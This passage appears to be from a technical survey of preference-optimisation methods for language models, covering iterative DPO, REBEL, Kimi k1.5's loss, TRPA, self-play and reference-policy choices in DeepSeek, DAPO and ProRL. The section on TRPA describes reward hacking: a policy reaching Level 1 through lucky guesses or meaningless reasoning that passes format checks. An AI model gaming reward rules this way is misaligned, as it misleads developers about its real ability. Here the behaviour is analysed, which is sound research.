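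A gain of 0.4 points on GSM8K's 1,319 test problems is about five more correct answers, well within sampling error. The experiment shows that an averaged reference can be harmless, but gives little reason to prefer one. It also differs from the BPO test in ways that favour stability. Abas and colleagues used fixed data, trained all of the model's weights and set $\beta$ to 2 instead of 0.1. With $\beta=2$, a margin of only 1.5 cuts the gradient factor to 0.047. They describe the averaged reference as a soft trust region centred near the previous version of the policy, but at this averaging rate the centre is about 200 steps behind.

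### Iterative DPO

Iterative DPO moves the reference only between rounds of training. After each round, the current policy writes new responses, a judge ranks them, and the policy becomes the reference for the next round. Sequential DPO uses the same reference rule without new responses. Each stage trains on a different preference objective, and the reference is the model at the start of the stage. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) describes this setup as reflecting practical fine-tuning pipelines. Its experiments use the original model as the reference for evaluation, because margins from a moving reference return to zero at the start of each stage and would not be comparable across stages.

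*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* reports that M-DPO worked better with a changing reference than with a fixed one, which is some evidence for moving the reference between rounds. In the ideal case where every round reaches its optimum, iterative DPO takes exact old-policy steps with $\lambda=\beta$, so nothing limits the total movement.

*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) stud ​ies what happens when both the responses and the reference follow the policy. Chen, He and colleagues proved that with aggressive updates and mostly on-policy data, iterative IPO can oscillate without settling if preferences are cyclic, or collapse toward a single response if preferences follow a consistent order. They found similar behaviour in DPO and identified settings that guarantee convergence.

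The collapse can be fast. Suppose judges prefer one of two responses 80 per cent of the time, and the policy starts by giving each a probability of 0.5. Each completed round of IPO adds $0.3/\beta$ to the log-odds of the preferred response. At $\beta=0.1$, its probability is 0.953 after one round and 0.998 after two. The policy then almost never gives the other response, even though judges prefer it 20 per cent of the time.

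An experiment on personality traits shows this accumulation in a real model. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) used DPO to give a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model a slight trait, such as superstitious optimism. In each later round, they treated the latest model's responses as preferred and the original model's as rejected. When training continued from the latest model, which was also the reference, the trait usually grew stronger and in some runs reached an extreme. When every round restarted from the original model, the trait grew only with a constant learning rate and a large dataset, and even then it stopped growing after the second round. Restarting changes both the initial weights and the reference, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

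### How label errors pass between rounds

In Roe and colleagues' experiment, the trait grew because the labels always favoured it. The effects of mistaken labels can accumulate in the same way, just as a faulty reward keeps its influence through repeated old-policy steps. If the supervised model remained the reference, a later round trained to completion on correct labels would remove the error entirely. When the reference is the previous round's policy, the correct labels must first outweigh the error already in that policy.

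Fu and Xue (2026), in *TPMM-DPO*, measured the effect of label errors on a Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion parameters. They ran three rounds of iterative DPO on Anthropic's helpfulness data. A larger reward model ranked the new responses in each round, and they then swapped the preferred and rejected responses in a random share of pairs. Their remedy, TPMM-DPO, builds each new reference from a weighted average of all the policies so far. It learns the weights from preference data, with a bonus for spreading them across several policies. The table gives the share of comparisons that each policy won against the supervised model, as judged by GPT-4.1-nano:

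| Method | Round | No swaps | 10% swapped | 30% swapped | 50% swapped | 70% swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 58.2 | 56.8 | 53.0 | 50.6 | 49.2 |
| Iterative DPO | 2 | 62.0 | 61.5 | 55.4 | 50.1 | 46.7 |
| Iterative DPO | 3 | 63.9 | 59.7 | 53.2 | 49.0 | 42.8 |
| TPMM-DPO | 2 | 66.1 | 62.9 | 57.4 | 51.3 | 48.5 |
| TPMM-DPO | 3 | 70.8 | 68.4 | 58.9 | 50.1 | 46.4 |

With no labels swapped, iterative DPO improved in every round. With 10 or 30 per cent swapped, the third round undid part of the second round's gain. Fu and Xue also cite the steep decline at 70 per cent as a sign that errors accumulate, but most labels are wrong at that rate, so even a method that learned from them perfectly would get worse every round.

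Random swaps at lower rates should slow learning without reversing it. If 80 per cent of judges prefer a response, swapping 10 per cent of labels reduces its apparent support to 74 per cent, still a clear majority. The decline in the third round therefore needs a further cause, such as the policy fitting individual wrong labels in a dataset of 12,000 pairs. The moving reference would then carry those errors into the next round.

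TPMM-DPO partly restores a fixed anchor, because its average includes the supervised model and the early policies. With 10 per cent of labels swapped, third-round scores were 59.7 per cent for iterative DPO, 63.7 for a simple average and 68.4 for learned weights. TPMM-DPO was also 6.9 points ahead with no labels swapped, so much of its benefit may have little to do with label errors. Fu and Xue did not test three rounds with the supervised model as the reference throughout, which would have shown whether the moving reference caused the decline.

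Another option is to check a policy before making it the reference. *ATLAS* (2026) does this in a method called EvoDPO, which updates the reference between training phases only if the policy passes a check based on recent prompts and scored responses. This is similar to TRPO's line search, which also tests a new policy before accepting it, but EvoDPO's check controls only when the reference moves and does not limit how far the policy can move from it.

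## Preference losses built from an old-policy step: REBEL, Kimi k1.5, TRPA and self-play

TR-DPO and iterative DPO take a loss derived for a fixed reference and then move the reference. REBEL and the training objective of Kimi k1.5 instead start from the best policy for a single old-policy step and turn it into a loss, which makes them the most direct transfer of TRPO's idea to preference training. *Optimization Issues in KL-Constrained Approximate Policy Iteration* (2021) notes that some researchers call the underlying KL-penalised step "exact TRPO". TRPA adds TRPO's penalty to DPO's loss, and self-play methods use the old policy as both an opponent and an anchor.

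### REBEL's squared loss

With an old-policy penalty of weight $\lambda$, the best policy for one round is proportional to $\pi_k(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}$. Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, solved this for the reward, as DPO does with its fixed reference:

$$r(x,y)=\lambda\log\frac{\pi_{k+1}(y\mid x)}{\pi_k(y\mid x)}+\lambda\log Z_k(x).$$

As in DPO, the normalising constant cancels between two responses to the same prompt:

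$$r(x,y)-r(x,y')=\lambda h_k,\qquad h_k=\log\frac{\pi_{k+1}(y\mid x)}{\pi_k(y\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_{k+1}(y'\mid x)}{\pi_k(y'\mid x)}.$$

Here $h_k$ is a margin measured from the old policy. A language model cannot satisfy this equation exactly for every possible pair, so REBEL fits it by least squares. In each round, the current policy writes two responses to each prompt and a reward model scores both. Gradient descent then lowers the average of

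$$\big(\lambda h_k-[r(x,y)-r(x,y')]\big)^2,$$

and the trained policy becomes the old policy for the next round. The second response can also come from a fixed dataset.

Suppose the old policy gives two responses probabilities of 0.10 and 0.20, their rewards are 0.8 and 0.3, and $\lambda=0.5$. The reward difference is 0.5, so the target margin is 1:

| Margin $h_k$ | Predicted reward difference | Loss | Effect of the gradient |
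|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.25 | Raises the margin |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.04 | Raises the margin |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 | None |
| 1.4 | 0.7 | 0.04 | Lowers the margin |

At the target, the odds of the first response over the second have risen from 0.5 to 1.36. REBEL's gradient reverses past this target, unlike DPO's, which never reverses on a pair with one label. IPO's gradient also reverses, but its target is the same for every pair, whereas REBEL's grows with the reward difference.

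A single pair still determines only the odds between its two responses. If the responses keep their combined probability of 0.30, they end at 0.173 and 0.127, but probabilities of 0.058 and 0.042 would fit equally well, with the remaining 0.20 going to other responses. REBEL is less exposed to this problem than DPO because it draws new pairs from the latest policy. A poor response that has gained probability starts to appear in those pairs, where its low reward counts against it.

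In the next round, the margin starts again from zero. If the same pair comes up, its odds rise from 1.36 to 3.69, so the movement accumulates as it does with any repeated old-policy step. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) proves that repeated exact steps of this kind lead to the starting policy restricted to the highest-reward responses. If three correct answers share the top reward and start with probabilities of 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02, they end at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, keeping their original proportions, while all other answers end at zero.

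### REBEL's guarantee

If the fit were exact for every pair, REBEL would carry out the mirror descent step itself. Performance could then never fall. With rewards between 0 and 1, no response's log probability would change by more than $1/\lambda$ in a round. Gao and colleagues consider an exact fit an unrealistic assumption, so their main theorem requires only that the average squared error is at most $\varepsilon$ on pairs like those in the training data. After $T$ rounds, at least one of the learned policies $\hat\pi$ then satisfies

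$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\le O\!\left(\sqrt{\tfrac1T}+\sqrt{C\varepsilon}\right),\qquad C=\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)},$$

where $\pi^*$ is any policy chosen for comparison and $\mu$ is the source of the second response. If $\pi^*$ always gives a response that $\mu$ produces once in a million attempts, $C$ is a million, and $\varepsilon$ must be about $10^{-8}$ to keep the second term near 0.1.

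This result guarantees that some policy in the sequence is good, whereas TRPO guarantees that each policy is at least as good as the last. It also contains no limit on distance. Instead, $C$ reflects the risk that an estimate fails away from the data, as in the coverage results for DPO.

REBEL resembles TRPO more closely in the direction of its update. Gao and colleagues proved that applying one step of Gauss-Newton, a standard least-squares method, to REBEL's loss gives a natural gradient update, which has the same direction as TRPO's. In this update, the second response is a baseline that reduces noise. In practice they used ordinary gradient descent, which avoids calculations with the Fisher matrix. But REBEL also lacks TRPO's line search, so it never checks how far a round has moved the policy.

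### Results with REBEL

Gao and colleagues trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts and used GPT-4 to compare the summaries with human-written ones. The results are averages over three runs:

| Method | 1.4B: win rate | 1.4B: KL from supervised model | 2.8B: win rate | 2.8B: KL from supervised model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 42.7% | 29.6 | 53.7% | 64.3 |
| Iterative DPO | 47.2% | 29.7 | 63.1% | 28.1 |
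| PPO | 51.7% | 29.3 | 67.4% | 27.2 |
| REBEL | 55.1% | 32.6 | 70.2% | 29.0 |

The comparison with iterative DPO is the most informative, because that baseline replaced REBEL's squared loss with DPO's and used only which response had the higher reward. REBEL's lead of 7 to 8 points suggests that the size of the reward difference is also useful. At 6.9 billion parameters, REBEL's advantage over other online methods nearly disappeared. It won 78.1 per cent of comparisons, against published results of 77.6 for PPO and 77.9 for RLOO, which uses the average reward of a prompt's other responses as a baseline.

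In a second experiment, Gao and colleagues tested the value of repeated rounds. They started from the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B, sampled five responses per prompt, and trained on the best and worst. They trained DPO on the same data as REBEL's first round.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2, length-adjusted | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 22.9 | 22.3 | 8.10 |
| DPO | 44.9 | 34.0 | 8.11 |
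| REBEL, round 1 | 48.3 | 34.5 | 8.13 |
| REBEL, round 2 | 50.0 | 30.4 | 8.07 |
| REBEL, round 3 | 49.7 | 30.0 | 8.01 |

In the first round, the old policy is the starting model, so the gain over DPO comes from the loss and not from a moving anchor. Later rounds raised the AlpacaEval score slightly but lowered the other two. Gao and colleagues suspect overfitting to the training set, but repeated updates toward an imperfect reward model would produce the same pattern, and the experiment cannot distinguish the two explanations.

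### The squared loss in Kimi k1.5

Kimi Team (2025), in *Kimi k1.5*, used a similar loss to train a large reasoning model. At the start of each iteration the current model becomes the reference, and the optimiser is reset as well. Unlike REBEL, the method fits each response separately, so $Z_k$ does not cancel. Kimi Team replaced $\lambda\log Z_k$ with the average reward $\bar r$ of the responses sampled for the prompt, which gives the loss

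$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_k}\left[\left(r(y)-\bar r-\lambda\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_k(y)}\right)^2\right].$$

The replacement is accurate only when $\lambda$ is large. If 10 per cent of responses earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, the average reward is 0.10. The exact term is 0.105 at $\lambda=10$ but 0.77 at $\lambda=0.1$.

Expanding the square shows what the shortcut changes. If $\bar r$ is the true average and both of REBEL's responses come from the old policy, Kimi's loss equals

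$$\tfrac12\,L_{\mathrm{REBEL}}(\pi)+\lambda^2\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_k\,\|\,\pi)^2.$$

The second term penalises distance from the old policy, with the divergence taken in the same direction as in TRPO. It increases when the sampled responses lose probability as a group. Pairwise losses such as REBEL's cannot measure this shared drop, so the approximation, though apparently crude, adds a restraint they lack.

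Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) derived the exact optimum of Kimi's loss in *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization*. They proved that the loss solves an old-policy step with both the usual KL penalty and a chi-squared penalty whose weight adjusts to the rewards. For rewards of 0 and 1 and a success rate of $p$, the chi-squared penalty is close to $\tfrac12\,p(1-p)\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_k}\big[(\pi(y)/\pi_k(y)-1)^2\big]$ when $\lambda$ is small, so lowering $\lambda$ does not remove it. χPO uses the same combination of penalties around a fixed reference, whereas Kimi's loss centres them on the policy that generated the responses, as TRPO's argument requires.

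The chi-squared penalty matters most when success is rare. At $\lambda=0.1$ and a starting success rate of 10 per cent, the exact KL step would raise the rate to 99.96 per cent in one round, while the optimum of Kimi's loss would raise it to about 75 per cent. Starting from 50 per cent, both would raise it above 99 per cent.

A few samples give a poor estimate of $Z_k$. Suppose the success rate is 1 per cent and the algorithm estimates $\lambda\log Z_k$ from 15 other responses. The estimate is 0 if none succeeds and 0.73 if one does, while the average reward rises only from 0 to 0.07. In Xu, Lu and colleagues' experiments, training with the estimated constant was highly unstable and could collapse, even with a much larger $\lambda$.

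They trained two Qwen models on about 17,000 math problems and made 16 updates per batch of responses, except in the on-policy run. The table shows average accuracy on AIME 2024 and 2025, using the best $\lambda$ they tried for each model. GSPO is a variant of GRPO that clips one ratio per response.

| Method | 7B | 30B mixture-of-experts |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 13.8% | 32.2% |
| GSPO | 13.8% | 44.0% |
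| On-policy gradient | 18.5% | Not tested |
| Kimi's loss | 19.6% | 44.0% |

Kimi's loss clearly beat GRPO, but it only matched GSPO on the larger model. Much of its lead over GRPO on that model therefore reflects GRPO's known instability on mixture-of-experts models. On the smaller model, training with Kimi's loss did about as well as on-policy training and ran more than four times as fast, because it generates text in larger batches. These results support using the squared loss to keep learning from stale data without clipping.

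### TRPA: a fixed reference and an old-policy penalty

Su, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Preference Approximation*, kept DPO's fixed reference and added a penalty for moving away from the old policy. Their method, TRPA, minimises

$$-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\pi_k}\big[\log\sigma(\beta_w h)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_k(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x))\big].$$

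The margin $h$ uses the fixed reference, and the old policy $\pi_k$ writes both responses. Fixed rules, not people, decide which response is preferred. They sort responses into four levels:

- Level 1: correct format and correct answer.
- Level 2: correct format but a factual error.
- Level 3: correct format but incomplete or illogical reasoning.
- Level 4: wrong format.

TRPA pairs responses from different levels. The coefficient $\beta_w$ is larger when the preferred response is at Level 1. Su and colleagues borrowed this asymmetry from research on how people weigh gains and losses. When all responses to a prompt share a level, GRPO gets no learning signal, but TRPA still trains on them. It raises their probabilities if they are all at Level 1 and lowers them otherwise.

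The combination resembles the update with two KL penalties, where $\beta$ determines the policy that training converges to and $\lambda$ affects only the speed. Here, however, the fixed reference does not set a finite target for the margin between a higher-level response and a lower-level one, because the rules always prefer the higher level and DPO's loss keeps falling as the margin grows when preferences are certain. The old-policy penalty slows that growth, and the length of training determines where it stops.

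### Testing TRPA's improvement guarantee

Su and colleagues say that TRPA guarantees steady improvement toward the optimum of the KL-regularised objective. Their theorem concerns the mismatch between the true preference probabilities and those implied by the policy's margins. Let $F(\pi)$ be the average mismatch over pairs that $\pi$ itself writes, and $F_k(\pi)$ the average over pairs from the old policy. Lower values are better, and the theorem states that

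$$F(\pi)\le F_k(\pi)+4(U+2\log2)\sqrt{D^{\max}_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_k\,\|\,\pi)},$$

where $U$ is the largest mismatch on any pair. Since $U$ cannot be negative, the coefficient is at least $8\log2\approx5.5$.

TRPA's bound resembles TRPO's, except that its penalty contains a square root. TRPO's penalty is second order in the step size $x$, so a short enough step always leaves a net gain. The square root makes TRPA's penalty first order, so the gain is $gx$ and the penalty is $bx$. If $b$ exceeds $g$, the theorem can't guarantee a net gain however short the step is.

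For usual settings, $b$ exceeds $g$. A small step changes the margin by at most $2\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$ on average, and the mismatch changes by at most $\beta$ per unit of margin. The gain is therefore at most $2\beta\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, while the penalty is at least $5.5\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, so the theorem cannot certify any small step unless $\beta$ is above about 2.8. At $\beta=0.1$, a common value in DPO, the penalty is at least 28 times the largest possible gain.

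This difficulty comes from the surrogate itself, so a tighter proof would not remove it. TRPO's surrogate has the same gradient as true performance at the old policy, so its error is second order. Here, changing the policy affects $F$ through both the margins and the pairs the policy generates. $F_k$ includes only the effect on the margins, so its gradient is generally wrong even at the old policy.

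The algorithm also doesn't use the penalty in the theorem. Su and colleagues replaced the square root of the KL divergence with the divergence itself because the slope of the square root approaches infinity near zero. Below 1, however, the square root is larger than the divergence, by a factor of 10 at a divergence of 0.01 and 100 at 0.0001. This factor grows without limit as steps shrink, so no fixed $\lambda$ can make up for it. The paper says that the theorem still covers the modified loss, but the inequality does not support this.

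Even a falling $F$ would not guarantee better responses. A policy that always writes the same response has $F=0$, however bad that response is, because the true and implied probabilities that a response beats itself are both one half.

Su and colleagues also prove that online DPO, which draws its pairs from the current policy, does not target the regularised optimum, and they suggest that this explains its weaker results. Their proof differentiates through the sampling of the pairs. TRPA holds its pairs fixed when computing the gradient, and if online DPO does the same, its gradient is also zero at that optimum. The main differences between the two losses are then the old-policy penalty and the asymmetric $\beta$.

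### TRPA's experiments

The main test used puzzles about an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. Su and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 4,500 puzzles with three to seven people, and tested it on those sizes and on two sizes that were not in the training data. They used the same amount of training data as Logic-RL, an earlier method that applies reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards to these puzzles.

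| People in the puzzle | Before training | Logic-RL | TRPA | OpenAI o3-mini-high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (unseen) | 0.49 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 0.11 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 6 | 0.06 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| 7 | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| 8 (unseen) | 0.01 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Average | 0.191 | 0.889 | 0.938 | 0.935 |

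Most of TRPA's advantage over Logic-RL came from the two largest puzzle sizes. On five mathematics benchmarks, TRPA raised the average score of a distilled 7-billion-parameter reasoning model from 0.57 to 0.63.

In Su and colleagues' GRPO run on the puzzles, accuracy levelled off near DeepSeek-R1's average of 0.807, and the policy's entropy fluctuated more than TRPA's. Online DPO was about as stable as TRPA but wrote longer responses throughout. This comparison does not isolate the effect of the old-policy penalty, because TRPA also has the asymmetric $\beta$.

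In an ablation, Su and colleagues used the same $\beta$ for every level but kept the old-policy penalty, and TRPA finished with lower accuracy than GRPO. TRPA's lead therefore depended on using different $\beta$ values across levels. The old-policy penalty may still have contributed to stability, but measuring that would require a run that removes only the penalty.

TRPA avoided a common problem of DPO, in which preferred responses become less likely during training. On three-person puzzles, the probabilities of preferred and rejected responses both rose relative to the reference for the first 1,600 steps. After that, the preferred responses' probabilities kept rising while those of the rejected responses fell. Su and colleagues attribute this to sampling from the current policy, which is plausible because the training pairs keep changing with the policy.

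### Does TRPA eliminate reward hacking?

TRPA is still open to reward hacking, although Su and colleagues claim that it eliminates the problem because it learns from preferences and has no reward function. Its four levels are a score, and TRPA trains the policy to raise that score. If a response reaches the right answer by a lucky guess or satisfies the format check with meaningless reasoning, the rules can place it at Level 1, and TRPA then makes that response more likely. Kimi Team faced the same risk with rule-based rewards and removed prompts that were easy to hack.

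The levels do prevent a policy from gaining by pushing a learned reward model's score higher, because nothing ranks above Level 1. However, this protection comes from the rules, and GRPO has it too when it trains on the same rules. The results on eight-person puzzles are good evidence that the model learned more than a trick specific to its training set, but they do not test what happens when the rules are wrong.

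### Preferences that run in a cycle

REBEL and Kimi's loss both need a reward for each response. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) explains that models that derive preferences from a single score cannot represent cyclic preferences, because a cycle would require $r_A>r_B>r_C>r_A$.

A population's preferences can form a cycle even when no individual's do. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* gives an example with three responses and three equally common types of people. The first type prefers response 2 to response 1, the second prefers 1 to 3, and the third prefers 3 to 2. Each type is indifferent between the other pairs. If indifferent people split evenly, two thirds of the population supports each of the three preferences.

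Now suppose the first type is slightly less common, at 30.3 per cent, compared with 34.8 per cent for each of the others. Response 1 then has the highest reward in a Bradley-Terry model, so maximising reward without a KL penalty produces a policy that always gives response 1. Yet people prefer response 2 to response 1 about 65 per cent of the time.

The alternative is to look for a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. In this example, this policy gives responses 1 and 2 with probability 0.348 each and response 3 with probability 0.303. Small changes in the population change these probabilities slightly, whereas the reward-maximising policy can switch abruptly from one response to another.

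Finding the equilibrium requires a preference model, which takes two responses and estimates the probability that a person prefers the first. A reward model scores each response relative to those in its training data. A preference model largely avoids this dependence on the training data because it takes both responses as input.

### Self-play: SPPO, INPO and Nash-MD

Self-play methods score each response by its chance of beating a response from an opponent, usually the old policy. A policy beats itself half the time on average, so the score minus one half averages zero under the old policy, as an advantage does. These methods recompute the scores against each new policy, which makes them closer to TRPO than methods that train repeatedly on fixed labels.

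Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPPO, 2024) takes an old-policy step on these scores, with the squared loss

$$\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_k(y)}-\frac{1}{\lambda}\Big[P(y\succ\pi_k)-\tfrac12\Big]\right)^2.$$

SPPO's loss has the same form as Kimi's, as a reader pointed out in a comment on Hugging Face. The one half in SPPO's loss is the average score, so SPPO approximates the normalising constant in the same way.

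Old-policy steps alone do not converge when preferences are cyclic. In the example with equal numbers of each type, the equilibrium gives each response a probability of one third. If the policy starts at 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25, one exact step with $\lambda=0.1$ moves it to 0.48, 0.36 and 0.16, and the equilibrium's KL divergence from the policy rises from 0.057 to 0.100. Every later step increases the divergence further as the policy circles the equilibrium. The average of the policies can still approach the equilibrium if the steps are small enough, but using that average exactly would mean storing every version of the model.

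A fixed reference can stop the circling. If the reference is uniform and both penalties have a weight of 0.1, the same first step reduces the divergence from 0.057 to 0.027. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) explains that a KL penalty toward a reference also gives the game a unique equilibrium. However, unless the reference is already an equilibrium of the original game, the policy generally settles somewhere that another policy could beat.

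*Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (2024) introduced INPO, which uses both anchors. It plays against the old policy and measures margins from a geometric mixture of the old policy and the fixed reference. Like REBEL, it fits pairs with a squared loss, so the normalising constant cancels. It needs only one label per pair, not an estimate of each response's chance of winning.

Nash-MD, from *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, uses a similar mixture as both the anchor and the opponent. Its theoretical advantage is that the latest policy converges, so there is no need to average policies across iterations.

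| Method | Opponent | Fixed reference | What the proof shows after $T$ rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO | Old policy | No | The average policy's duality gap is of order $1/\sqrt T$ |
| INPO | Old policy | Yes | The duality gap is of order $1/\sqrt T$ |
| Nash-MD | Mixture of old policy and reference | Yes | The latest policy's KL distance from the penalised equilibrium is of order $1/T$ |

The duality gap measures how much a player could gain by switching to the best reply, and is zero at an equilibrium. These results assume exact or nearly exact steps, which language-model training can only approximate.

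Nash-MD is also harder to run because it has to sample the opponent's responses from the mixture. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) describes a practical version in which one parameter moves the opponent between the current policy and a fixed policy. Both players keep a KL penalty toward the fixed reference at every setting. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* notes that online IPO corresponds to pure self-play, where the opponent is the current policy, so a loss designed for fixed pairs can also approach an equilibrium when the current policy generates the responses.

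### Later methods

*Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent* (2025) speeds up INPO's convergence by using the previous round's preferences to anticipate the next round's. This "optimistic" step reduces the duality gap at a rate of $1/T$ instead of $1/\sqrt T$. Ignoring constants, a gap of 0.01 would take about 100 rounds instead of 10,000. A training run with three rounds, like REBEL's on Llama 3, is far too short for these rates to be informative.

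Jia (2025), in *Bootstrapping LLMs via Preference-Based Policy Optimization*, gives the old policy a different job. The method, PbPO, keeps a set of all reward models that fit the collected preferences reasonably well. In each round it chooses

$$\pi_{k+1}=\arg\max_{\pi}\;\min_{r\in\mathcal R_k}\big[J(\pi,r)-J(\pi_k,r)\big],$$

where $J(\pi,r)$ is the policy's expected reward under model $r$ and $\mathcal R_k$ is the set of plausible models. The old policy is the standard that the new one must beat, and there is no penalty for distance from it.

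This preserves the part of TRPO's argument that TRPA's theorem lacks. Choosing the old policy again gives zero improvement under every reward model. The best choice therefore has a worst-case improvement of at least zero, so performance cannot fall if the true reward is in the set. TRPO reaches the same conclusion by subtracting a penalty that is zero at the old policy.

Jia also proved that the total shortfall from the best policy over $K$ rounds grows roughly in proportion to $\sqrt K$, so the average shortfall per round shrinks. The proof assumes that the true reward is a linear function of known features and that the algorithm can solve the max-min problem exactly. Neither assumption holds for a large language model, and the practical version of PbPO takes a limited number of gradient steps on both the policy and the reward model.

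## Which anchors published training recipes keep

Almost every published recipe for large-scale reinforcement learning limits how far the model moves from the policy that generated the latest responses, usually by clipping. Recipes differ more in how they use the second anchor, the reference policy. Some penalise distance from it throughout training, others replace it every few hundred steps, and many have dropped it. The choice depends partly on whether the reward comes from a program or a learned model.

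### DeepSeekMath and DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek introduced GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), its report on a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. Training started from a supervised model, and a learned reward model scored 64 responses to each question. The loss included a KL penalty toward the reference policy with $\beta=0.04$. DeepSeek made only one update per batch, so clipping had no effect and the reference penalty was the only active anchor.

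The same report describes an iterative version. In each iteration, DeepSeek trains the reward model further on the policy's new responses, mixed with 10 per cent of older data, and makes the current policy the new reference. The anchor therefore moves when the reward estimate is updated, much as TRPO re-estimates advantages each time it re-centres the trust region.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) used GRPO on a much larger scale, mostly with rule-based rewards. For R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained directly from a base model, $\beta$ was only 0.001 and the latest policy replaced the reference every 400 steps, giving 26 references over the 10,400-step run. Each batch of 8,192 responses supplied 16 updates, so each reference lasted 25 batches. The old policy was at most 15 updates behind the current one, while the reference could be almost 400 behind.

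Such a small $\beta$ barely changes which policy is optimal, though the penalty can still slow training down. If two responses differ in reward by 1, the KL-regularised optimum multiplies the odds of the better one by $e^{1/\beta}$, which is about 72 billion at $\beta=0.04$ and about $10^{434}$ at $\beta=0.001$.

R1's clipping was also loose. In the first reinforcement learning stage DeepSeek set $\epsilon$ to 10, which allows ratios from −9 to 11. A ratio cannot be negative, so clipping never stopped a response from becoming less probable. The upper limit is tighter if the ratio covers the whole response, as in R1's formula, than if it covers a single token, as in DeepSeekMath's. A 1,000-token response reaches a ratio of 11 when its tokens become on average 0.24 per cent more probable. DeepSeek found that a smaller $\epsilon$ cut off the gradients of many tokens and hurt performance, while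 a larger one could make training unstable.

### DAPO and the recipes without a reference

*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, removed the reference penalty. It argues that RLHF is meant to adjust a model's behaviour without moving far from the initial model, but that learning to reason at length moves a model far from it anyway, so the restriction is unnecessary. It kept clipping, with Clip-Higher, and made 16 updates per batch.

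This argument is incomplete, because a policy can move a long way in a harmful direction. DAPO's rule-based reward completes it, because the rule is equally accurate whichever policy wrote the answer. The reward is 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for anything else.

The experiments do not measure the effect of dropping the KL penalty, because the developers did not test its removal as a separate step. They started from plain GRPO, which scored 30 per cent on AIME 2024, and reached 50 per cent by adding their techniques one at a time. Clip-Higher added 2 points. Dynamic sampling, which skips prompts whose responses are all correct or all wrong, added the most, at 8 points.

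*UloRL* (2025), a recipe for very long responses, also removes the penalty and cites DAPO. *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's open model family, calls removal common practice and cites GLM-4.5 as another example. It reports that training without the penalty allowed freer updates and caused neither over-optimisation nor instability. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a model for science and mathematics problems, removes the penalty because the policy and a reference model would not both fit in the memory of its developers' two GPUs.

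The penalty remains common in research papers, and the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) says that most include one. It describes the penalty as preventing excessive drift in each update, but a fixed reference restrains the total drift since the start of training.

### ProRL's reference resets

NVIDIA kept the reference but replaced it during training. Its recipe, *ProRL* (prolonged reinforcement learning), is designed for runs of thousands of steps on checkable tasks. In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), NVIDIA applied it to a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. NVIDIA used a clipping range of 0.8 to 1.4, four updates per batch, and a $\beta$ of 0.0001.

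NVIDIA's researchers argue for keeping a reference penalty because their starting model could already write coherent reasoning, so they saw some value in staying near it. They observe that the arguments for removing the penalty often apply to base models with no supervised fine-tuning. But Jia and colleagues trained the same distilled model without a reference penalty, and its AIME 2024 accuracy still rose by 15.5 points. A good starting model therefore does not make the penalty essential, though neither group compared final accuracy with and without it.

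In NVIDIA's comparison, the policy's entropy fell sharply early in training with plain GRPO and no penalty, so the model soon produced very similar responses. A penalty of 0.0001 reduced the fall, as did Clip-Higher and a bonus that rewards entropy when it drops too low. Recipes that drop the reference can therefore preserve variety in other ways.

NVIDIA's researchers reset the reference policy because they found that the KL term could come to dominate the loss as training continued, leaving the policy being trained little room to improve. When validation scores fell or stopped rising, they copied a recent policy into the reference and cleared the optimiser's state, its running record of past gradients.

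The clearest evidence comes from the first two of eight consecutive runs. When NVIDIA extended the first run, scores on Codeforces programming problems dropped sharply. When it instead reset and started a second run with the same settings, validation scores kept improving. This shows that the reset helped, but not whether the new reference or the cleared optimiser was responsible. Later runs also changed the data, the rewards, the number of responses per prompt and the maximum response length. The final gains over the starting model, including 14.7 per cent in mathematics and 13.9 per cent in coding, come from all these changes together.

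NVIDIA changed the schedule in the later *Scaling LLM Reinforcement Learning with Prolonged Training Using ProRL v2*, resetting the reference every 200 to 500 steps, or sooner if KL divergence jumps or validation scores stall. These resets leave the optimiser's state intact. The model continued to improve over more than 3,000 steps, so long training evidently does not require clearing that state. But NVIDIA also changed several other parts of the recipe and reported no run with a fixed reference.

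### How a tiny penalty can dominate the loss

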